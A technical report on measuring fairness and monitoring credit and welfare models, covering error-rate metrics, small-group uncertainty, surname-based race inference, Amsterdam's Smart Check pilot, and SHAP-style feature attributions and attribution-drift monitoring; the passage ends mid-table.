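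*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to score defendants' risk of being arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. The paper showed that when base rates differ this much, a score that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal error rates.

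A lender can equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold, but the result may not seem fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one threshold, the false positive rate is 26.7% in the higher-risk group and 9.3% in the lower-risk group. Lowering the threshold for the lower-risk group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, nearly equal to the other group's, and also brings the false negative rates close together. But the change doesn't help anyone in the higher-risk group, and it wrongly flags many more people in the lower-risk group, including some whose estimated risk would be too low to be flagged in the higher-risk group.

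*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the related objection that a group's false positive rate can fall without the model treating anyone better. In the lender's table, the model wrongly flagged 280 of the 2,400 reliable borrowers in group B. If the lender signs up another 3,000 people from group B who all repay and are never flagged, the rate becomes 280 out of 5,400, or 5.2%. That matches group A's rate, but the same 280 people still have lower limits. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

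These objections are strong reasons not to treat the false positive rate as conclusive, but it still matters because it measures a reliable person's risk of losing credit. The objections also depend on base rates, which may be unjust or badly measured. COMPAS's base rates, for instance, are calculated from arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

A lender can find out how much of a gap in error rates comes from differences in the groups' mix of cases. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a group's results with those of the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of inputs, outcomes or scores. If a gap disappears once the default rates match, the default rates account for it, though they may not excuse it.

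People's judgements of whether a gap is fair depend on what they believe caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about each group, or when models trained separately on each group did equally well. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to find it fairer to keep the difference. Many participants came from computer science mailing lists and data science networks, so the result may not hold for the public, let alone for patients. It does suggest that there is no agreed standard for a vendor to build in. A dashboard can show all of these gaps, but someone at the lender still has to decide which ones matter and be ready to defend that choice.

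### Small groups

Suppose the lender chooses the false positive rate. Among borrowers who repaid, the model wrongly flagged 8 of 40 (20%) in a small group and 120 of 1,000 (12%) in a large one. A dashboard that ranks segments by this rate would put the small group near the top.

Analysts usually show the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses the Wilson interval for rates like these. This interval runs from about 10% to 35% for the small group and from 10% to 14% for the large one. The small group's true rate could therefore be the same as the large group's, or well over twice as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 8 percentage points, the lender would need roughly 200 reliable borrowers in the small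 group, five times as many as it has.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring this uncertainty leads to both raising false alarms over random variation and missing real harms. It also warns that the bootstrap, a popular way to get an interval by resampling the data, is unreliable for very small groups. A minimum group size, like SliceLine's, excludes these noisy results, but it also hides results for the people the lender knows least about.

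*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) has a better rule, which is to treat a group too small to test as unresolved rather than fair. It recommends publishing the raw gap, the interval, the number of people and the smallest difference the data could have detected. The lender can then collect more data or combine similar groups. If the lender suspects harm in a group that will never be large enough to test, it has to look for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which features the procedure uses and how staff apply it.

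### When nobody recorded the group

Lenders often have no group labels. US rules generally bar them from asking about race except for mortgages, and many companies elsewhere never ask. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. Those members chose to share it, so they can't be treated as representative of the rest.

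The common substitute in the US is to infer race from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose that 40% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the borrower's neighbourhood, but only 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. BISG multiplies the two figures for each race, which gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The chance that the borrower is Black is then 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives, which is wrong wherever relatives live near each other.

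Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group misclassified 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, about a third, as White. The paper gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but that is the share of people classified as Black who were Black. The method correctly identified only 65% of the Black voters.

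Mistakes like these tend to shrink the measured gap in error rates. For example, the lender's model might wrongly flag 12% of reliable Black borrowers and 6% of reliable White ones. If a quarter of the people classed as Black are White, and a tenth of those classed as White are Black, the lender will measure rates of 10.5% and 6.6%, a gap of 3.9 percentage points instead of 6.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to who gets flagged, but in practice they often are related. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums for Black and White voters. Misclassifying voters' race would by itself have made the gap 36% smaller. Instead, the gap was 29% larger when measured with inferred race than with reported race, while the gap for Asian voters was 14% smaller. Both the method's errors and insurance prices vary by neighbourhood. Premiums in this dataset varied only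 by ZIP code, age and gender, so the effect of location may be stronger than it would be for a lender. But *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business loans in which such errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

BISG's errors also vary with income. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that BISG recognised about half of Black voters in Florida and North Carolina, against about 85% of White voters, and that it tended to class minority voters in wealthier neighbourhoods as White. A lender using BISG could therefore leave out of its measured Black group the borrowers its model is least likely to flag. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised at least 80% of Black voters in both states from full names and counties. The comparison put BISG at a disadvantage because it used only surnames and counties, rather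 than surnames and smaller neighbourhoods.

A lender can avoid some of these errors by using the probabilities directly instead of assigning each borrower to one group. The borrower in the example would count as 0.67 of a Black borrower and 0.33 of a White one when the lender adds up flags and repayments. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that probabilities allow unbiased estimates in some settings where fixed labels do not. LinkedIn uses probabilities this way, with one team holding them and another holding the model's scores. The teams combine the two under encryption so that only the group totals become readable, and LinkedIn then deletes the individual estimates.

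Xin and colleagues cite work showing that inferring race from surnames and addresses generally gives only a range of possible gaps between racial groups, not an exact figure. A lender that uses inferred race should report this range. Where the law allows, it should also ask a sample of customers to state their race, because otherwise it cannot know how wrong the inferences are for its own borrowers.

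### Outcomes that never arrive

So far the lender has given flagged borrowers a lower limit and then watched whether they repaid. Suppose it refuses them instead. The table of 1,000 borrowers from the start of the report now looks like this:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | ? | ? | 150 |
| Accepted | 40 | 810 | 850 |

The lender still knows that it refused 15% of applicants, a figure it can compare between groups, and that 4.7% of the people it accepted defaulted. But it can no longer compute precision, accuracy or either error rate, because these depend on whether the 150 refused applicants would have repaid. If all 150 would have repaid, the false positive rate is 150 out of 960, or 15.6%, and if none would have, it is zero. The false negative rate could be anywhere from 21% to 100%.

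Software can hide the fact that rejected loan applicants have no recorded outcomes. If a tool drops records without outcomes, only accepted borrowers remain, and the model flagged none of them. The tool will then report a false positive rate of 0% for every group, which makes the groups appear to be treated equally.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people, and considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes for those who were refused. But the second model can learn only from applicants the lender accepted. If refused applicants differ from them in ways that no feature records, its predictions will be wrong for the refused applicants, and possibly more wrong for one group than another.

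The lender could learn more by lending to a random sample of the flagged applicants. If it lent to 15 of the 150 and 9 repaid, its best estimate would be that 90 of the 150 would have repaid. But with only 15 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from 36% to 80%, and splitting the loans by race or sex would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison. The lender also loses money on each test loan that goes bad. A large lender can afford enough of these loans to get a useful answer, but a small one may be able to compare only its refusal rates.

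### Checking month after month

Repeating the comparison every month raises the risk of a false alarm, just as searching many segments does. If each monthly check is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monitors whose error margin is valid for any single date chosen in advance from those with a wider margin that holds for all dates at once. A lender that looks at its dashboard every month and acts on the worst result needs the wider margin.

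A method called CUSUM suits gaps that grow slowly. Suppose the gap in false positive rates is normally 2 percentage points and the lender tolerates 1 more. Each month the lender adds any excess over 3 points to a running total, or subtracts any shortfall, but never lets the total go below zero. After a single bad month, the total soon falls back to zero if the gap returns to normal. But if the gap stays at 5 points, the total rises to 2, 4 and then 6, and an alarm set for a total of 5 goes off in the third month. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between groups of patients in hospital models, and describes the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

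CUSUM detects a change, but an auditor may want to know whether a gap is acceptable. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a test for this. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 5 percentage points. After each new case, the test finds the gap above the tolerance that best fits the data and the gap within the tolerance that best fits them, then compares the two fits. The auditor stops when one fits much better or when the budget runs out. In the lender's data, 20% of reliable borrowers in the small group were wrongly flagged, against 12% in the large group. A gap above 5 points fits these data only about 1.1 times as well as a gap within it, so the auditor would have to continue.

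In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the test often reached no verdict within a realistic budget when a model's gap was close to the tolerance. Comparing how often the model correctly picks out people with a given outcome also took far more data than comparing selection rates, because only people with that outcome count, such as the 100 defaulters in every 1,000 of the lender's borrowers. The researchers treat their stopping thresholds as working rules and do not claim exact guarantees about how often the test will be wrong.

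A fairness monitor can take years to reach a verdict. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, in date order, using a monitor designed to flag a gap of more than 10 percentage points in error rates between groups. The monitor reached no verdict in the first two years of records. The paper considers this delay minor for a tool that stays in use much longer, but it is not minor for the people the tool scored in those two years.

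### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam faced most of these problems at once. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of the city's welfare model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists versions of the model and its code, and ran their tests on data it could not legally share. The two main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the methods and figures, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is the MIT Technology Review article.

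When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to make the caseworker's decision instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

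Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings are fairly easy to inspect. It scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcode. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These were atypical, since over half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The label also recorded the judgement of city staff, so the model could learn any prejudice in that judgement.

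The choice of standard made a great difference to how biased the first model seemed, as the figures from Lighthouse Reports show.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Their false positive rate, in the third row, was 70% higher. In the last row the difference is reversed, with flags on Dutch applicants wrong more often. This happens for the reason Chouldechova gave, which is that the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that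 staff considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating.

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and it was also biased against men. Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers' errors. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

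To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants, and they did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. After retraining, the model's false positive share was almost the same for both groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

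The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such unfairness becomes harder to check for with each further division, because the groups get smaller.

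The live pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing the right people to flag. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

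The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, but some of it could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% excess would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, a difference within the range of random variation. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because the two accounts disagree on whether a caseworker reviewed each application during the pilot.

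Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city told the journalists that the project had cost roughly €500,000, not counting a €35,000 contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

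Within months, monitoring revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed, but it could not show the city how to repair the model or determine how much bias was tolerable. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. A lender that switches off an unfair model should likewise measure the bias of whatever replaces it.

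### How many organisations check

Amsterdam checked far more than most organisations do. The best figures on ordinary practice come from American hospitals, which use predictive models mainly to estimate patients' risks. In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2024, 82% of hospitals with such models said they had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% for bias. 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. About a fifth of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked for bias.

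These are hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer "yes" after a single comparison of men and women or after monthly monitoring of a dozen groups. It also matters whose patients the evaluation used. In a study of the 2023 survey, reported by MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on the hospital's own data.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports, from the 2025 survey, that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was writing up notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A note can be wrong in many ways and to many degrees, so a hospital has to decide what counts as an error before it can compare error rates between groups of patients.

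## How feature attribution scores are computed and monitored

Error rates can show a lender which borrowers its model gets wrong, but not why the model rated a particular borrower high-risk. Explainability tools address this with feature attributions, which are scores that divide a model's prediction among its features. The calculation doesn't use the outcome, so a lender can compute the scores as soon as the model makes a prediction. They describe how the model reached that prediction, but not whether it was right.

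### The Shapley calculation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's features using the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a profit among people who worked together. Zhang and colleagues used the same value to divide a fall in performance among several changes.

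Suppose the lender's model uses only income and postcode. Its average predicted risk of default is 0.10, but it predicts a risk of 0.30 for one borrower. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 between income and postcode, using the average predictions the model makes with only some of the borrower's details.

| What the model knows about the borrower | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.16 |
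| Postcode | 0.14 |
| Income and postcode | 0.30 |

If income comes first, it adds 0.06 and postcode then adds 0.14. If postcode comes first, it adds 0.04 and income then adds 0.16. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income receives (0.06 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.11 and postcode receives (0.14 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.09. The two scores add up to 0.20.

With more features there are more orders, but the principle is the same. Let *n* be the number of features, *S* any set of features that leaves out feature *i*, |*S*| the number of features in that set, and *v*(*S*) the predicted risk when the model knows only the features in *S*. The score for feature *i* is:

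score of *i* = sum over every *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

For each set of other features, the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that set comes before the feature, and the second is what the feature adds to that set. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With two features, each share is one half, which gives the averages above.

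SHAP scores are easy to misread because a feature's score can differ from how much the prediction would change without that feature. Income alone adds 0.06 to the prediction and postcode alone adds 0.04, but together they add 0.20, perhaps because a low income raises the predicted risk more in this postcode than elsewhere. SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally, which gives postcode a score of 0.09. Without the postcode, the prediction would fall by 0.14, to 0.16.

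Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction into a sum of scores has these three properties: the scores account for the whole prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's contribution. This is a good argument for averaging over the orders. But the proof takes the four predicted risks in the table as given, and the lender has to make some choices to calculate them.

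### Filling in the missing features

A model that takes an income and a postcode usually can't make a prediction from income alone. To get the 0.16, the lender keeps the borrower's income, fills in the postcodes of other borrowers one at a time, and averages the predictions. These other borrowers are called the background data.

The choice of background data determines what the scores explain. If the background data is all past borrowers, whose average risk is 0.10, this borrower's scores add up to 0.20. If it were only people who have already missed a payment, whose average risk might be 0.40, the scores would add up to −0.10, so at least one feature would count in the borrower's favour. Both sets of scores are valid, but a lender that stores scores without recording the background data will not be able to interpret them later.

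Some tools instead fill in a single baseline value for each feature. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 algorithms, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show that the resulting scores can be arbitrary. Their example uses a baseline of zero for every feature. A man's gender scores 0 if the data codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the model makes the same predictions either way. Using averages as the baseline removes the problem for linear models, but the baseline may then describe a person who is half male and half female.

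Correlated features make it harder to choose how to fill in postcodes. In the marginal or interventional version, the lender draws them from all past borrowers, which ignores any link between postcode and income. In the conditional or observational version, the lender draws them only from borrowers with similar incomes, which keeps the link.

The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) demonstrate this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with two features that are each 0 or 1, with equal probability, and always match. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the predictions are:

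| What is known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First feature | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, knowing the second feature reveals the first, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. The second feature scores half of (1 − 0.5) plus half of (1 − 1), or 0.25, the same as the first. In the marginal version, the second feature scores 0 and the first gets the whole 0.5.

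Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then used the marginal version as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so measuring one input's effect means changing that input while leaving the others alone.

However, the marginal version can combine values that never occur together, such as a large existing debt and no credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be almost arbitrary, but those predictions still count towards the score.

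Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on what the scores are for. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of their values, one by one, with the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the marginal scores. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, making them depend on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores identified more of the 40, because they spread credit among genes with related activity instead of only those the model used.

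The loan result was almost inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, in which a feature's marginal score equals the change in the model's log-odds when that feature is set to its average. Ranking by that score therefore picks the most effective changes first. Real applicants also can't just set their incomes to the average. Still, the choice of score should depend on its purpose. A lender that wants to know how its own model reached a decision should use marginal scores, while a researcher who wants to know what predicts default may prefer conditional ones.

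The same researchers trained a model to predict deaths from four features that did not include body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with the other features. The researchers suggest this could help expose a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature, which the next section examines.

### Faster SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

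Exact SHAP scores quickly become slow to compute, because each added feature doubles the number of feature sets. Four features have 16 sets and 30 have over a billion, and each set needs a prediction for every background case. Kernel SHAP samples these sets at random and estimates the scores by regression. It works with any model, but it can be slow, and two runs on the same borrower may give different scores. Other variants use the structure of a particular kind of model. For a linear model, the marginal score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the borrower's value and the average. TreeSHAP works on models made of decision trees. One version calculates marginal scores exactly, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background cases, and another approximates conditional scores without going through the background cases each time. If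 a dashboard labels its scores only "SHAP", readers therefore can't tell whether they are marginal or conditional. FastSHAP trains a second model to predict the scores. Most of the computation happens before the first explanation, but the scores are approximate, and retraining the second model changes them.

LIME is older than SHAP and also works with any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it to approximate a complicated model near one case with a simple one. To explain a borrower's risk, LIME creates many randomly altered copies of the borrower's record, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The user has to decide what counts as close, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) notes that the random sampling adds uncertainty. According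 to Lundberg and Lee, LIME with its usual settings lacks some of the three properties above, so its scores may not add up to the prediction. Kernel SHAP is in effect LIME with weights that restore those properties. LIME is slow because it fits a new model for every case. Mougan Navarro (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, found that LIME took far longer than TreeSHAP on a tree-based model, and that the gap widened with more cases or features.

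Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and measures how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. A feature's score is its change in value multiplied by the average sensitivity. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (2, 3). The sensitivity to the first input is the current value of the second, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the first input scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second scores 3 × 1 = 3, and the two scores add up to the output, 6. One calculation at each step covers every feature, so the method is practical for images with many thousands of pixels, but it needs access to the inside of the model. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels score zero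 even where the model responded to their darkness.

### What the dashboards display

Monitoring products use these scores at several levels. Fiddler, another vendor, described a typical arrangement in its 2024 documentation. A user writes a database query to select a segment of the data, then clicks on a row to see how much each feature contributed to that prediction. For the segment or the whole dataset, Fiddler reports "feature impact", which it calculates by randomly altering each input and averaging the size of the change in the prediction.

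Averaging the sizes of a feature's effects prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. If a feature raised the predicted risk by 0.05 for half of the lender's borrowers and lowered it by 0.05 for the rest, its average effect would be zero but its average size would be 0.05. However, the average size doesn't show whom the feature helped or harmed. Fiddler recommends a separate chart for direction.

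A whole-model average can also hide a feature's larger attributions in one segment. If the average size of postcode's attribution is 0.01 for 90% of borrowers and 0.11 for the other 10%, the overall average is only 0.02.

WhyLabs displayed feature attribution scores but left customers to calculate them. Its documentation page *Model Explainability*, written while the tool was in private beta, allowed any method but recommended absolute Shapley values. Customers uploaded the scores with their data profiles. They could then view the most influential features for a whole batch or a segment, track the scores of individual predictions, and compare batches from different dates or from before and after retraining. A customer that changed its method or background data between two batches could therefore mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the model.

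WhyLabs also automatically classified the most important features as "critical features", so that customers could select them when setting up monitors. Monitoring only these features reduces the number of alerts, but a feature's importance does not reliably predict how much harm a fault in its data would do. If nearly all of a lender's borrowers had credit histories of about the same length, that feature's scores would be close to zero, even if the model was very sensitive to it. If the data supplier then changed the units from months to years, many predictions could change because of a feature not marked as critical.

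### Attribution drift as an alarm

If the scores for new cases differ from those for old ones, the model is using its inputs differently, even though nobody has changed it. Some products, including Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Google Vertex AI, can send an alert when this happens, according to Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*.

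Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, tested whether attributions can reveal changes that simpler monitors miss. In one simulation, they shifted a feature that did not affect the outcome. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the model's predictions and SHAP scores stayed the same, so a monitor based on the scores would have avoided a false alarm. In another, the model predicted the product of two features. They raised the correlation between the features from zero to 0.2 without changing the range or average of either. Tests on each feature separately found no change, but the SHAP scores changed clearly.

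In a third simulation, the model added two features together, and the researchers swapped the ranges of their values. The distribution of predictions stayed the same because the changes cancelled out, but the attribution scores for both features changed. Monitoring the scores would therefore detect a swap that monitoring predictions would miss, though monitoring either input directly would also detect it.

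For real data, the researchers built a detector that computes attributions for validation cases and new cases, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its features in much the same way on both sets. If it does better, its coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed.

The researchers trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people had long commutes, then applied it to 2018 data from every state. California had changed least, as one would expect. They found the largest change in Puerto Rico, whereas Mougan Navarro's later thesis reports the largest change in Kansas for the same task. The ranking may therefore depend on details of the method.

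The thesis compares the detector with other monitors in two tests that increase a shift step by step. In the first, two simulated features become more strongly correlated. In the second, which used two kinds of model, a social group absent from the training data makes up a growing share of the cases in a census dataset. The figures below are correlations between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift, so a monitor that tracked the shift perfectly would score 1.

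| What the monitor compares | Rising correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, using the detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Predictions (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The detector did well in both tests, but a plain test on the inputs tracked the new group just as well, and comparing predictions worked nearly as well throughout. Comparing predictions also takes much less computation, since it requires no attributions. The detector's main advantage is that it points to the features involved. The thesis provides weaker evidence for the method in the last row, which SageMaker's developers have used. Large changes may not show up in a ranking, because a feature's contribution can double without changing its rank.

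All of these tests measure whether a monitor responds to a shift, not whether the model has become less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of performance, and that it can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes unless the outcomes are available. Their detector would miss the large employer's closure in the earlier example, because the closure changes none of the inputs at first.

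### When a changed score means worse performance

Decker and colleagues object that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals worse performance. Attributions can be unstable under small changes to the inputs, so recalculating them on drifted data may give unreliable results. The common shortcut of worrying only when an important feature drifts can also mislead, because the model may stay accurate despite the drift. If the lender's borrowers all became richer, the scores for income would change a great deal, but the model might be just as accurate.

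One solution is to explain the model's error instead of its prediction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an experiment with a hospital model that predicted durations. The researchers swapped the labels of two rooms in the data. The overall error did not visibly change, but the part attributed to one of the rooms changed sharply. Charting the error in this way also revealed a previously unrecognised, temporary corruption of the hospital's data. However, the hospital needs the outcomes to calculate the error.

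Decker and colleagues' method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), is designed to do something similar before the outcomes arrive. It first pairs new cases with old ones to minimize the total difference between paired cases, a technique called optimal transport. It then assumes that each new case will have the same outcome as its partner. It replaces different combinations of the new case's features with its partner's, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in estimated error among the features.

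Suppose a supplier mistakenly records a borrower's ten years of credit history as ten months, and XPE pairs this borrower with a past borrower who had ten years of history and repaid. If the model predicts a risk of 0.60 with the faulty value and 0.10 with the past borrower's value, XPE attributes the extra estimated error to credit history, so the lender knows which data to check.

This works only if the shift has changed the inputs without changing the outcomes. The researchers prove that if the probability of each outcome differs by at most a small amount between paired cases, the estimate of average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) is off by at most twice that amount. It is reasonable to assume that outcomes are unchanged when a camera lens is dirty or a data feed is broken, but not when an employer has closed, because past borrowers with the same details are no longer a guide to who will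 repay. A variant called XPPE measures how each feature's shift affects the model's uncertainty without guessing outcomes, but a model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

The researchers tested both methods on four sets of images, adding eight kinds of corruption, such as fog and spatter. They had the original images, so they could restore parts of each corrupted one and measure how much the error fell. The correlation between XPE's scores and these measured changes ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. It ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, and was mostly close to zero, for a method that compared ordinary attributions before and after the shift, much as existing monitors do. In another test, the researchers trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices. As the share of women among the new speakers grew, XPE and XPPE attributed more of the effect to the frequencies that distinguish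 men's and women's voices, while the simpler methods showed no such change.

The results were much weaker on tabular data, the kind a lender has. The researchers chose a column at random in each of four datasets, deleted a quarter of its values and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then checked whether the column's score matched the real change in error from case to case. XPE's correlations were 0.12 or less in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and 0.43 in the other. XPPE did somewhat better, with correlations of up to 0.42, but several were close to zero. The simpler methods generally did worse, with no correlation above 0.10.

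A lender should therefore treat attribution drift as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that the model needs retraining. An engineer can often check the same day whether the feature with the changed scores contains faulty data. If the data is sound, the lender should mark the affected borrowers as a segment and measure the model's error rate for them when their loans mature.

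## Whether feature attributions can reveal discrimination

WhyLabs presented its explainability dashboard as a way to check whether a model relies on features that could introduce bias, such as gender in a mortgage model. If gender is near the top of the dashboard's list, the lender has reason to investigate. But a model can treat men and women differently even if gender is at the bottom of the list with a score of zero, or missing from it.

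### Zero scores for a protected attribute

With the marginal version of SHAP, a lender can guarantee that race scores zero by leaving it out of the model, even if the model uses postcode to cut the credit limits of everyone in mostly Black neighbourhoods. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) compares checks that rely on this score to "fairness through unawareness", which means removing a protected attribute and assuming that the model is then fair.

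An attribute can also score zero in a model that uses it. Suppose the lender used only sex and length of credit history, and flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 22%. Half of its borrowers are women and half of each sex have short histories, so the average predicted risk is 16.5%. The scores are in percentage points.

| Borrower | Predicted risk | SHAP score for sex | SHAP score for credit history |
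|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, short history | 24% | 0 | +7.5 |
| Man, short history | 20% | 0 | +3.5 |
| Woman, long history | 5% | −4 | −7.5 |
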